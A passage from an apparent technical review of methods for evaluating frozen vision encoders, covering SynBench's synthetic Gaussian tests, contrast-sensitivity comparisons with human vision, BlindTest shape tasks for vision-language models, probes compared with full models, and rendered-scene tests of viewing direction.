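Ko and colleagues argue that their score ranks models more consistently than other measures do, because it places ViT-B/16 above ViT-B/16-in21k at all five sample sizes they tried. The validation loss of a trained probe, by contrast, ranks the in21k version higher at 4,096 images and ViT-B/16 higher at the other sizes. However, their score's ranking of the two SimCLRv2 networks reverses between 2,048 and 8,192 images.

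### Letting neighbouring pixels vary together

Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so Ko and colleagues built a second version of the test, in which each pixel value is correlated with the three before it and the three after it in the same colour channel. They did so after noticing that the first version ranked ViT-B/16 above ViT-L/16, although linear probes on ViT-L/16 were more accurate on three real datasets: CIFAR-10, the house numbers of SVHN (68.9% against 65.4%) and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet (86.6% against 74.7%).

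| ε | ViT-B/16, independent pixels | ViT-L/16, independent pixels | ViT-B/16, correlated pixels | ViT-L/16, correlated pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

With correlated pixels, the encoders tie at ε = 0 and ViT-L/16 leads at every higher value, which matches the results on the real datasets. This changes the ranking only below ε = 0.6, because ViT-L/16 already led at 0.6 and above with independent pixels. At ε = 0, the setting used for the main results, the revised test still can't distinguish two encoders whose accuracy on TinyImageNet differs by 12 points.

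The change affected other encoders more. ResNet50-SimCLRv2 dropped from 0.66 to 0.24 at ε = 0, below all four DINO models, while ViT-S/16-DINO barely changed and took first place. A developer choosing between these encoders by score would therefore pick a different one depending on the assumption about noise.

Ko and colleagues defend the correlated version as closer to real images, as measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID runs two image collections through a fixed network and compares the averages and covariances of the outputs. The distance to CIFAR-10 fell from 438 to 399, and the distances to the other two datasets fell by similar amounts. *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) notes that FID is sensitive to the choice of network and to its Gaussian assumptions, so a drop of about 10% is weak evidence. The noise also remains very far from photographs. By Ko and colleagues' own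 figures, ImageNet-21k has an FID of 115 to CIFAR-10 and 301 to a set of handwritten digits.

They also tested statistically whether the three datasets could have come from the Gaussian distributions, and the test rejected neither version of the noise. But the test reduces each image to a single number, its distance from the centre relative to the spread. A test that cannot distinguish photographs from independent noise is too weak to show that the two are alike.

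### Choosing ε for a robust probe

Besides ranking encoders, Ko and colleagues used the SynBench score to choose a setting for training robust linear probes. A robust probe learns from altered images instead of the originals. During training, an attack algorithm searches within a distance ε of each image for the version the probe handles worst. A larger ε gives more protection but may reduce accuracy on unaltered images, and finding a good value normally means training several probes. Ko and colleagues proposed using the ε at which an encoder's SynBench score peaks.

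The table shows the difference in accuracy on TinyImageNet, in percentage points, between robust probes and an ordinary probe. The first number in each cell is the change in ordinary accuracy and the second is the change in accuracy under attack.

| Encoder | Score peaks at | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.2 | 0 / −1.0 | +0.7 / +2.5 | +0.6 / +2.4 |
| ViT-B/16-in21k | 0.2 | +0.3 / +1.3 | +0.3 / +2.0 | +0.2 / +2.0 |
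| ViT-L/16 | 0.2 | −0.1 / +4.2 | −0.2 / +6.6 | −0.3 / +0.7 |
| ViT-Ti/16 | 0 to 0.1 | +0.3 / +1.1 | −1.5 / +0.4 | −1.9 / +2.2 |

For the three larger encoders, the recommended value gave the best accuracy under attack, or tied for it, including on CIFAR-10. The exception was ViT-Ti/16, whose score is practically zero everywhere, so its peak means little. Its largest gain under attack came at ε = 0.3, which lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.9 points. The 2022 version of the work by Ko and colleagues also tested ViT-B/32 on a mix of normal and corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where the recommended value lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

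These results support the method less than they appear to. In all three successes the score peaks at ε = 0.2, so always using 0.2 would have worked equally well. Also, ε is a distance between representations in the score but a distance between images in the robust probe, and there is no general reason for the best values to coincide. With correlated pixels, ViT-L/16's score peaks at 0.3, where its gain under attack on TinyImageNet was only 0.7 points instead of 6.6.

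The peak may not even reflect robustness. The robust optimum has weights w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ, where I is the identity matrix and λ grows with ε. (At the optimum, the worst shift z points along w, so z = λw. Substituting this into Σw = μ − z gives the formula.) Statisticians also use this formula, which adds a constant to every variance, to stabilise a classifier when they have too few samples to estimate Σ well.

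If the representations were exactly Gaussian and the estimates exact, the score would always be highest at ε = 0, because each task's contribution to the score grows with accuracy. A peak at 0.2 must come from estimation error or from representations that are not Gaussian. With only 2,048 images, estimation error is a plausible cause. If it is the cause, the peak should move towards zero as the sample grows, which would be easy to check.

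### Scores for later encoders

Ko and colleagues scored a few more encoders in an appendix. Three versions of Swin V2, a transformer that processes the image in local windows, scored 0.21, 0.25 and 0.27, matching the order of their ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning. Two encoders that learned from images and text, EVA-02 (2023) and CoCa (2022), scored 0.11 and 0.44. This CoCa model uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels, as ViT-B/32 does, so large patches alone don't explain ViT-B/32's near-zero score.

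The public code by Ko and colleagues can score a model with a single command, but its repository lists no results for newer encoders, and nobody appears to have published SynBench scores for DINOv2, DINOv3, SigLIP 2 or Perception Encoder. The evidence therefore comes from models several years older than those a developer would consider today, mostly from networks trained on ImageNet alone or on ImageNet-21k. Current encoders are trained on far larger datasets and could score higher or lower.

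### Is this a minimum test?

Ko and colleagues call SynBench a "necessary" and "minimum" test. They argue that a poor result must come from the encoder, since biased data can't explain it, and that a weakness on such simple data could cause failures in real tasks. They concede that synthetic data miss details of those tasks, so a good score is little assurance of good performance on them. They recommend an ordinary linear probe whenever a developer has representative data.

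Some useful encoders fail this test, so passing it isn't strictly necessary for an encoder to be good. ViT-B/32 scores about 0.02, yet a linear probe on it reaches 92.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.0% for ViT-B/16. EfficientNet-B3 scores zero with 2,048 images, but its average accuracy on real tasks is within half a point of ViT-B/16's. A near-zero score may be a good reason to test an encoder further, but it isn't enough to reject one.

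Part of the explanation may be that noise is unlike the photographs in the training data. Ko and colleagues answer that mixtures of Gaussians can capture the contrast, texture and edges in small patches of photographs. They also cite theoretical work in which linear models make similar errors on simple Gaussian data and on more complex mixtures. The first point does not cover the default test, which uses independent pixels rather than covariances taken from photographs. The second does not cover it either, because the theoretical result is about linear models, not deep encoders.

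Chung and Kim provide better evidence that noise can be informative. For 26 encoders, they estimated how many independent kinds of small change to an image have a substantial effect on the representation. When they measured this on Gaussian noise, training had reduced the number in every encoder, and the encoders with the smallest reductions tended to be best at matching arrangements of simple shapes (correlation 0.68). So at least one useful property of an encoder can be measured on noise, but this doesn't show that sensitivity to faint differences in brightness is another such property.

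That sensitivity may even be undesirable. Small changes in overall brightness don't alter what a photograph shows, so an encoder that ignores them may classify photographs better, but it would fail SynBench for the same reason. If this were the main cause of low scores, encoders trained to ignore changes of colour should be near the bottom. SimCLR's training randomly distorts the colours of each image and rewards the network for giving similar outputs, yet the two SimCLRv2 networks have the highest scores in the standard test.

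Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues offer an explanation for this in *Substance or Style* (2023). They applied 30 visible changes to ImageNet photographs, including blurring, recolouring and brightening, and trained probes to recognise the change made to each image. Their SimCLR encoder, a ViT-L/16, was worst at recognising shifts in hue, brightness and saturation. But most of its insensitivity came from a final projection layer, which developers normally discard after training. Linear probes on the layer before the projection identified the change in 88% of images, compared with 72% for probes on the projection itself.

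Rashtchian and colleagues also found that an encoder can keep such information, including brightness, and still recognise objects well. They trained a small network on frozen representations to predict both the object and the change. For CLIP, it was 84.4% accurate on the objects in unaltered photographs, compared with 84.6% for a network that predicted only the object. Results for the other five encoders were similarly close. However, the changes in this study were large enough for a person to see, unlike the differences in SynBench.

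The SimCLRv2 result is also less secure than the standard ranking suggests, because both networks fall behind the DINO models when neighbouring pixels are correlated. The result shows that training with colour changes doesn't force a low score, but it doesn't explain why ViT-B/32 or ViT-Ti/16 scores so badly. A more direct check would keep the noise and change the signal. The vector μ can point in any direction, so the two classes could differ by a faint stripe or edge instead of overall brightness. An encoder that failed only on brightness would probably have learned to ignore it, while one that failed on every pattern would have a more general weakness.

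## Experiments with simple patterns and shapes

Vision scientists have measured how faint a striped pattern can become before people stop seeing it. In *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics…?*, Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed such patterns to image encoders and compared the results with human data. Stripes also avoid a weakness of the standard SynBench test, in which overall brightness is the only signal.

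The comparison covers 45 models, 43 of which are image encoders. These include versions of DINO, DINOv2, OpenCLIP (an open-source collection of CLIP models), SAM and SAM-2 (which outline objects), and the encoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The other two, included as references, are raw pixels and ColorVideoVDP, a program that uses a model of human vision to predict visible differences between images.

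### Nine tests with stripes and noise

Most of the test images contain a Gabor patch, a set of stripes that fades towards the edges. Its contrast is the largest change in brightness from the background, as a fraction of the background's brightness. Its spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles per degree of the viewer's visual field. Cai and colleagues assumed 60 pixels per degree, so at two cycles per degree each cycle is 30 pixels wide.

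Six of the nine tests measure contrast detection, or how much contrast is needed to tell a pattern from a uniform image. Four of these vary the spatial frequency, using grey patches, red-green patches, yellow-violet patches and band-limited noise (random noise restricted to a range of frequencies). The other two vary image brightness and patch size. Two more tests measure contrast masking, or how much background stripes or noise make a patch harder to see. The last test, contrast matching, involves adjusting the contrast of wide or narrow stripes until they look as strong as a reference pattern.

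A person can report seeing a difference, but an encoder only outputs numbers. Cai and colleagues therefore strung all the output features for an image into one long vector and measured the angle between the vectors for two images:

S = arccos(a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)) / π

S is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions. For the cat representations (3, 1) and (2, 0) from the earlier example, the angle is 18.4 degrees and S is 0.10. Unlike a margin, the angle doesn't depend on how large an encoder's outputs are.

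To score detection and masking, Cai and colleagues took points along the human threshold curve and multiplied the contrast at each point by ten factors between 0.5 and 2. If an encoder had the same curve as people, S would depend only on the factor. For example, a pattern at twice the human threshold would produce the same angle whether its stripes were wide or narrow. The score is the rank correlation between the factors and the angles, where 1 is a perfect match. For contrast matching, the score is the root-mean-square error in the logarithm of contrast, so lower is better.

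### Where encoders resemble people

| Test | Raw pixels | ColorVideoVDP | Best encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency, grey patches | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.59 (OpenCLIP) |
| Frequency, grey noise | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.66 (OpenCLIP) |
| Frequency, red-green patches | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.84 (Stable Diffusion) |
| Frequency, yellow-violet patches | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.81 (Stable Diffusion) |
| Brightness | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.63 (MAE) |
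| Patch size | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.97 (SAM) |
| Masking by stripes | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.95 (DINOv2) |
| Masking by noise | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.98 (DINOv2) |
| Contrast matching (error) | 0.266 | 0.260 | 0.260 (DINOv2) |

No encoder follows the human contrast-sensitivity curve. People see grey stripes best at two to four cycles per degree and need more contrast to see wider or narrower ones. DINOv2 and the Stable Diffusion encoder also respond most strongly at middle frequencies, but their curves are shaped differently from the human one. The sensitivity of OpenCLIP and SAM-2 rises and falls irregularly from one frequency to the next.

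Some of the encoders' agreement with human perception is already present in raw pixels. Most encoders respond more strongly to larger patches, as people do, but a simple comparison of pixels shows the same effect. In contrast matching, only one of the 43 encoders does better than raw pixels, and only slightly. People see high-contrast stripes as equally strong at any width, and the angle between raw images hardly depends on width either. An encoder therefore only has to preserve this property, but most distort it.

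Masking gives better evidence that training produces human-like responses. All eight versions of DINOv2 beat raw pixels on both masking tests, and Cai and colleagues conclude that DINOv2 is closest to human vision overall. They suggest that photographs often show patterns on top of other patterns but rarely show faint patterns on uniform backgrounds, so training teaches masking better than detection. However, the DINOv2 version that scores 0.95 on masking by stripes scores 0.48 on patch size, far below raw pixels.

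Cai and colleagues also tried other measures of difference and chose the angle because it agreed best with the human data. This choice makes the model more likely to appear similar to humans, so the mismatches they found are more convincing than the matches.

### Is it a fault to differ from human vision?

Cai and colleagues state that they tested whether encoders resemble human vision, not whether they should. Some human limits have no obvious value for a computer. For example, people fail to see fine stripes partly because of the eye's optics and the spacing of its colour-sensitive cells, and an encoder has neither. Reduced sensitivity to very wide stripes is more useful, because it helps people recognise objects under uneven lighting.

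The detection tests also use patterns that rarely appear in encoders' training data. Cai and colleagues had to change the encoders' input to accept fractional pixel values, because the rounding in an ordinary image file is often larger than the faintest contrast people can detect. At the lowest contrast and a typical brightness in their tests, the stripes change a pixel's value by at most about 0.06 on the file's 0-to-255 scale. An encoder that doesn't detect such a faint pattern may work just as well in practice.

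Resemblance to human vision matters more when the job is to predict human judgements, such as whether people will notice the damage from image compression. For other jobs the evidence is mixed. Among DINO, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP models, Cai and colleagues found correlations with magnitudes of 0.55 to 0.8 between classification performance and agreement with people on masking and matching. However, in their main text they describe the scores as apparently unrelated to performance on higher-level tasks. The model families also differ in their training data, which could affect both accuracy and resemblance. A poor match with human vision is therefore a reason to test an encoder on the intended job, not a defect in itself.

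### Lines, circles and grids

Tests with drawn shapes, such as asking whether two lines cross, have right answers that don't depend on the limits of human eyesight. Researchers have mostly given these tests to vision-language models (VLMs), which answer questions about images in words. A typical VLM has an image encoder, a language model, and a small network called a projector that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use.

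*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known example, BlindTest, which has seven tasks. Models decide whether two circles touch or overlap, name the circled letter in a word, and count the crossings between two lines, overlapping shapes, nested squares, the rows and columns of a grid, and coloured routes on a simplified subway map. Four leading models of 2024 averaged 58%, while guessing would give 24% and the researchers expected people to score 100%.

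Newer models do much better. Qwen, the developer of a family of VLMs, lists recent scores on its page for Qwen3.5-27B:

| Model | BlindTest score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 50.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.9% |

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues reported the first four scores and the Qwen team reported the rest, so prompts and settings may differ. But the best models now score too high on the 2024 paper's test for its title, "Vision language models are blind", to describe them.

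The older errors are still informative because they had a pattern. Models did badly when shapes were close together and well when they were apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted circles correctly 66% of the time when they overlapped and 100% of the time when they were separated. Models also did better with familiar arrangements. All four were at least 83% accurate with five overlapping circles, but three of them fell to near zero with six. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted more than five circles, it answered "five" 99.7% of the time, presumably because the arrangement looks like the Olympic logo. The models also counted a grid's rows and columns much better when its cells contained words, as they usually do in documents.

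A model with a high score may still rely on familiar images in the same way. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tested models on classic visual illusions and on versions altered so that the correct answer changed. Many models gave the same answer to both, which suggests they recognised the illusion and recalled the usual response. BlindTest has been public since 2024, so models may also have trained on similar images. Researchers can check for this by generating new test images with a different style or layout, which is easy with drawn shapes.

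Leading models still did poorly on harder tests with simple shapes in mid-2026. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 17 tasks with five questions each, including counting connected regions and putting line crossings in order. Of the six models tested, GPT-5.5 answered the most questions correctly, 9 of 85, and Claude Fable 5 answered 3. Three people averaged 96%. No model answered any of the line-crossing questions correctly. Five questions are too few to rank models on a single task, but the overall gap between people and models is far too large to be chance.

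### Telling an encoder failure from a readout failure

These scores don't show which part of a VLM failed. If a model miscounts the crossings between two lines, the encoder may have lost information about the crossings, or the language model may have failed to use it. Researchers can distinguish these cases by predicting the answer directly from the frozen encoder's features and comparing those predictions with the full VLM's answers.

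Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tested the encoders of two small VLMs. They averaged each encoder's patch vectors and trained linear probes on the result to count crossings (none, one or two) and to decide whether two circles overlap.

| | Line crossings | Two circles |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| Probe on the CLIP encoder in Phi-3.5 | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Phi-3.5's own answers | 33.1% | 73.2% |
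| Probe on the SigLIP encoder in LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 100% | 100% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B's own answers | 37.8% | 83.6% |

Probes trained after the projector were just as accurate, so the information reached the language model in a form that a linear classifier could use. Both VLMs still did little better than guessing on line crossings.

The comparison is uneven, though, because the probes learned from 4,410 labelled images of lines and 8,880 of circles, while the VLMs had to answer without such training. A probe can show that an answer is present, but not that a general-purpose model should have found it. A probe's results also depend on its training images. One trained on nearly touching circles also worked on circles with wider gaps or larger overlaps, but one trained on those easier images did poorly on the nearly touching circles. A narrow training set could therefore have made the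 encoder look deficient.

An accurate probe on new images proves that the representation contains the information being tested, if the images contain no shortcut. A low probe score doesn't prove that it is absent, so researchers have to try nonlinear readouts, other layers and other ways of combining the patch vectors before they attribute the failure to the encoder.

### Encoders that outperform the systems built on them

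*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison with more encoders and tasks, mostly using photographs. It tested four encoders (DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and a ViT trained on labelled ImageNet photographs) both directly and inside VLMs that connect each one to the same language model, Vicuna. The VLMs' developers had trained only the projector, so each encoder was identical in both tests.

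Three of the tasks involve picking which of four candidate points in one image corresponds to a marked point in another. To evaluate the encoder directly on these tasks, Fu and colleagues chose the candidate whose patch vector had the smallest angle to that of the marked point. For depth, they trained a depth estimator on the frozen encoder. For art style, they compared texture statistics computed from the patch vectors. They also ran every VLM with a blank image to see how well it could do from the question alone.

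The table shows averages over the four encoders.

| Task | Encoder read directly | Complete VLM | VLM with blank image | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match points in one scene | 67.6% | 22.1% | 24.5% | 25% |
| Match parts of similar objects | 43.5% | 28.3% | 30.7% | 25% |
| Match parts with the same use | 33.4% | 16.3% | 15.8% | 25% |
| Choose the nearer object | 86.2% | 64.5% | 60.5% | 50% |
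| Match art styles | 73.1% | 50.6% | 43.8% | 50% |

The VLMs did little or no better with the image than without it. A sixth task, picking the odd one out among three-dimensional objects, showed the same pattern. DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of the six tasks when the encoders' representations were evaluated directly, but the VLM built on it was not the best VLM on any task. Fu and colleagues therefore warn against ranking encoders by VLM scores. The warning is sound, although most of these VLM scores are so close to chance that their order means little.

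Fu and colleagues looked for the cause in three ways. First, they repeated the direct readout after the projector and at each layer of the language model, and found that the useful information mostly remained until the last layer. Next, they trained up to ten extra input vectors per task as a better prompt, which helped only slightly. Finally, they fine-tuned the encoder, the projector or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, keeping the number of trainable weights the same. Fine-tuning the language model gave the largest gains on most tasks.

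Fine-tuning the language model also reduced its bias towards certain answer letters. On the task of matching parts with the same use, 52% of the original VLM's answers would have had to change for its letter frequencies to match those of the correct answers. Fine-tuning the language model cut this to 19%, whereas fine-tuning the encoder raised it to 59%.

Fu and colleagues gave the direct readout the locations of the marked points, while the VLM had to find the dots in the image and link each one to its letter. This extra work may explain part of the gap. Their attention maps fit that explanation, because the language model paid more attention to the marked points after fine-tuning. If so, the failure would still lie outside the encoder, but it would come more from locating the right patches than from comparing them.

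The language model does not explain every low score either. SigLIP scored 24.8% on matching parts with the same use when read directly, which is no better than guessing. A better language model may not help on this task, and only another readout could show whether SigLIP lacks the information.

### Later evidence on unused information

Liu et al. (2026) also conclude in *Seeing but Not Believing* that VLMs hold reliable visual evidence that they fail to use. They used the model's own attention in deep layers to find relevant regions, then highlighted them by masking. This improved accuracy in several model families without additional training, which is hard to explain if the encoder had already lost the evidence.

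Shkolnikov (2026) found a similar gap for continuous measurements. A linear probe on SigLIP 2 predicted finger-joint angles from photographs of hands with an average error of 6.1 degrees. The best written answers, from Qwen2.5-VL-3B after seeing three examples, were off by 20.0 degrees. These figures come from different models, but a probe on a layer of Qwen2.5-VL-3B itself had an error of only 7.3 degrees. Light fine-tuning on 2,000 images reduced the error of that model's written answers to 7.5 degrees.

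Much of this improvement may come from learning which angles are typical rather than from reading the image better. Shkolnikov also reports R², the share of the variation in the angles that each method explains. We can estimate from these values that always answering with the average angle would give an error of about 9 to 10 degrees. The original written answers were therefore worse than a constant guess, and learning the typical angles could alone have removed about half of the error during fine-tuning. The rest of the gain had to come from the images. Any study that compares a trained probe with an untrained VLM should include this constant baseline.

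In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues blocked parts of the self-attention in three CLIP-based VLMs and concluded that the language model can also make up for a weak encoder by enriching its visual features. In a related BlindTest result, the largest LLaVA-OneVision model was much better than the smallest at naming circled letters, although both use the same SigLIP encoder and the largest has a larger language model.

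These findings are compatible with those of Fu and colleagues. A language model may add context that helps identify an object and still fail to compare two exact locations. The VLM's score is therefore a poor measure of its encoder, since it can be too low when the language model doesn't use information from the encoder and too high when the language model supplies information the encoder missed.

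### Same or different

A linear probe can detect a relation between two objects only if the encoder has already done part of the comparison. Suppose an image contains two shapes, each either a square or a star, and the probe has to decide whether they match. If the encoder outputs 1 for each square and −1 for each star, the pairs fall on the same four points as the cats and dogs in the earlier example, so no linear probe can separate the matching pairs from the different ones.

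*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) tested whether vision models can tell if two objects are identical, using abstract shapes and other objects. Linear probes on a frozen CLIP ViT-B/16 had median accuracies between 80% and 100%, depending on the dataset. CLIP's representations must therefore contain more than a separate description of each object, unless the images have a shortcut that gives the answer away. The test images were of the same type as the training images, so these accuracies don't show that one probe would work across very different kinds of shapes.

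### Choosing a layer and a readout

Whether an encoder passes or fails can depend on which layer is tested. In Shkolnikov's tests on hands, the information about joint angles in the large ViTs grew until layers 16 to 20, then declined slightly towards the end. In the VLMs' language models, it was strongest in an early layer and declined afterwards. Fu and colleagues, however, found little loss before the language model's last layer, so how much information is lost seems to depend on the task and the model.

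Testing every layer and reporting the best one favours models with many layers, because one of them is more likely to score well by chance. Shkolnikov checked for this with repeated cross-validation, scoring the chosen layer on data not used to choose it, and the rankings did not change. A developer who plans to use only the last layer still needs that layer's score. If an earlier layer scores better, the developer could use it instead with little extra work.

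How the probe combines the patch vectors can matter more than the choice of layer. Shkolnikov found that a probe on the average of DINOv2's patch vectors explained 53% of the variation in head direction, while a probe that learned how much weight to give each patch explained 89%. Most patches in those photographs showed something other than the face, so averaging diluted the relevant ones. Learning the weights brought no improvement on tightly cropped photographs of objects. If a test image is a small shape on a large blank canvas, a probe on the average could therefore fail even when a few patch vectors contain the answer.

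## Experiments with rendered scenes

A renderer is a program that computes an image from a description of a scene, including its objects, lights and camera. To find out how an encoder responds to the camera's position, a researcher can change only that position and render the scene again. But six factors of variation with ten values each give a million combinations, so a factorial audit, which renders every combination, can include only a few factors.

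Changing one factor in the scene changes many properties of the image. As a camera moves around two balls, the nearer ball looks larger and the shadows shift. A probe that predicts the camera's direction might rely only on the size of a coloured blob. Such a probe can be accurate even if the encoder represents nothing about the scene's three-dimensional structure, and it may fail when the camera moves to a new position.

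### Simple measurements and coverage

Suppose a ball looks 100/d pixels wide from a distance of d metres. A researcher photographs it from 2 and 3 metres, where it is 50 and 33.3 pixels wide, and fits a straight line that predicts distance from width. From 2.5 metres the ball is 40 pixels wide and the line predicts 2.6 metres, which is nearly right. From 10 metres the ball is 10 pixels wide and the line predicts 4.4 metres.

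The training images cover the view from 2.5 metres but not the view from 10 metres. Within the range they cover, almost any measurement that changes smoothly with distance predicts it well, so an accurate probe there is weak evidence that the encoder represents distance.

One control is to give a simple predictor measurements of the scene, such as object sizes and shadow positions. If it matches the probe, the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the encoder computed anything beyond those measurements. Researchers can also train the same probe on the input embedding, the patch vectors before the first layer, to see how much a linear probe can get from the image before the network processes it. The most demanding control is to test both the probe and the simple predictor on scenes outside the range of their training data, where a rule that only fits that range tends to fail.

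### Unseen values and unseen combinations

*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021), an early large study of this kind, tested more than 2,000 models from 17 approaches on four image collections. Each model had to predict known factors of the images, such as an object's size and position. Some test images showed new combinations of familiar values, such as small squares and large hearts after training on large squares and small hearts. Others showed values between or beyond those in the training images.

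No model did well on all of these tests, and values beyond the training range were usually the hardest. The models' predictions for such values were too close to the training average. Schott and colleagues measured this by dividing how far the prediction was from the average by how far the true value was from it. In the ball example, the average is 2.5 metres, the true distance is 10 metres and the prediction is 4.4 metres, so the ratio is 1.9/7.5, or about 0.25. Almost all the ratios in the study were between 0 and 1. When only one factor was outside its training range, the models still predicted the other factors well.

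Accuracy fell most on MPI3D-Real, a set of photographs of objects attached to a robotic finger. It fell much less on Shapes3D, a set of rendered rooms, except for values beyond the training range. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using real rather than rendered images, because most factors in Shapes3D are colours of things that stay in one place, while in MPI3D a model has to find the finger before it can judge what is attached to it.

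The study also provides little evidence about frozen encoders, because Schott and colleagues fine-tuned the three pretrained networks they tested and trained all the other models on the four datasets alone. As a check, they gave the readout an ideal representation (the true factors, reordered and with some signs flipped), and the readout explained at least 99% of the variation in the test data. A simple readout can therefore work beyond what the training data covers if the representation has the right form.

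Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, studied how well networks handle new combinations of familiar visual factors, such as digit and colour. They first trained networks from scratch on two factors at a time. With three values per factor and two combinations for each value, the networks were almost perfect on familiar combinations, but their accuracy at recognising digits fell by about 78% when the digit-colour combination was new. Adding up to four times as many images of the same combinations left most of the gap, but adding new combinations closed it. In most datasets, networks trained on more than three quarters of the combinations were over 90% accurate on the rest.

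The networks that generalised well had nearly additive representations. In an additive representation, the vector for a red square is the sum of one vector for "red" and another for "square". This makes it possible to work out combinations that were missing from the training data:

red triangle = red circle − blue circle + blue triangle

Uselis and colleagues proved that two combinations per value are enough to train a linear classifier that classifies every other combination correctly, provided the representation is exactly additive and the vectors for different values are sufficiently independent.

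Uselis and colleagues then tested frozen encoders, including DINOv2 and CLIP, and found that their representations are partly additive. With two combinations per value, the best encoder was more than 90% accurate on at least one factor in each dataset. CLIP did best on colours, and DINOv2 on shape, size and orientation. No encoder was close to perfect on everything, and the results improved when the probe was trained on more combinations. They deliberately favoured the models by choosing checkpoints by test accuracy, so the remaining errors are stronger evidence than the successes. Pretraining has reduced the problem that Schott and colleagues found, but the range of the probe's training data still matters.

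### Two spheres at fixed pixels

*Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) combines the controls for simple measurements and for coverage in one experiment. Each scene contains a red and a blue sphere of equal size on a chequered floor, and the camera moves around them. The probe must predict the viewing direction α, the horizontal angle between the camera's line of sight and a line perpendicular to the pair.

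If the spheres moved across the image, their positions would reveal the direction. For every camera position, the renderer therefore calculates a zoom and an orientation that keep the centres of the two spheres on the same two pixels. The spheres' apparent sizes, the shading, the shadows and the view of the floor still change.

The training cameras lie on six circular paths that pass over both spheres' positions, so they reach the far side of the pair only at close range. The test cameras lie on four ellipses around the pair, and parts of these ellipses are far from any training camera. Ding measures the distance from each test camera to the nearest training camera in units of the spacing between the spheres. A view is within coverage if this distance is less than 0.25 and outside if it is 0.5 or more. The eight test scenes provide 200 views within coverage, 203 outside and 45 in between.

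Ding tested eight frozen models. Four are image generators trained to remove noise: PixArt-α, DiT-XL/2, Stable Diffusion 3 and Stable Diffusion 1.5. The other four are DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden patches. For each model, Ding averaged the patch vectors in a small square inside each sphere and trained a linear probe on the two averages. The probe predicts cos α and sin α, which avoids the jump between 359° and 0°. Random guessing gives an average error of 90°, and a larger error means the predictions tend to point the wrong way.

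The measurement baseline is a small neural network that takes as input the position and area of each sphere's outline and the area, offset and spread of each shadow. The table shows average errors, in degrees, on the elliptical paths.

| Source of the prediction | Within coverage | Outside coverage | Model's input embedding, within | Model's input embedding, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | 4.5 | 6.5 | 30.6 | 92.1 |
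| DiT-XL/2 | 4.4 | 8.3 | 20.6 | 73.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.1 | 7.7 | 28.6 | 78.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 6.5 | 22.3 | 40.1 | 81.9 |
| DINOv2 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 20.0 | 96.2 |
| MAE | 2.1 | 6.2 | 10.7 | 77.8 |
| CLIP | 2.6 | 8.0 | 16.2 | 97.8 |
| SigLIP | 3.0 | 7.5 | 19.3 | 79.8 |
| Small network on measurements | 2.4 | 63.4 | – | – |
| Linear map on sphere measurements | 9.3 | 101.6 | – | – |

Within coverage, the small network is as accurate as the best models, so an ordinary test would have given no evidence that the models represent anything beyond outlines and shadows. Outside coverage, the small network's error rises to 63°, while the error of probes on seven of the eight models stays between 6° and 8°. Probes on the input embeddings do far worse than probes on later layers, so the models' processing must have made the direction easier to read out.

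This is good evidence that the models' features contain more information than the baseline's measurements, in a form that a linear probe can use at new camera positions, but it doesn't rule out every simpler explanation. The baseline has no information about shading or the floor pattern, and a cue from either might work outside coverage. A geometric formula might also extrapolate better from the same measurements than a small neural network. Ding adds that the test views are new only to the probe, since the models' pretraining data may include similar ones.

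### A shared code for direction

The models could store direction differently in every scene, and a flexible probe might still decode it. Ding therefore tested for a simpler arrangement by subtracting the blue sphere's average patch vector from the red sphere's and tracking how the result changed along each camera path. If one code serves all scenes, the change should be close to

W × (cos α, sin α),

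with the same matrix W everywhere. The predictions then lie in a single plane within the high-dimensional space of features. In new scenes, this formula explained 87% of the variation along the paths for Stable Diffusion 3, about 70% for PixArt-α, DINOv2 and DiT-XL/2, and 41% for SigLIP.

A strong shared plane did not guarantee a reliable readout. Stable Diffusion 3 had the strongest shared plane and the worst error outside coverage, while MAE had a much weaker plane (53%) and the lowest error. Ding points out that a plane within one scene is unremarkable, because any feature that varies smoothly as the camera circles the objects will partly follow cos α and sin α. The fact that one W works for scenes with different spacings and object sizes is more informative.

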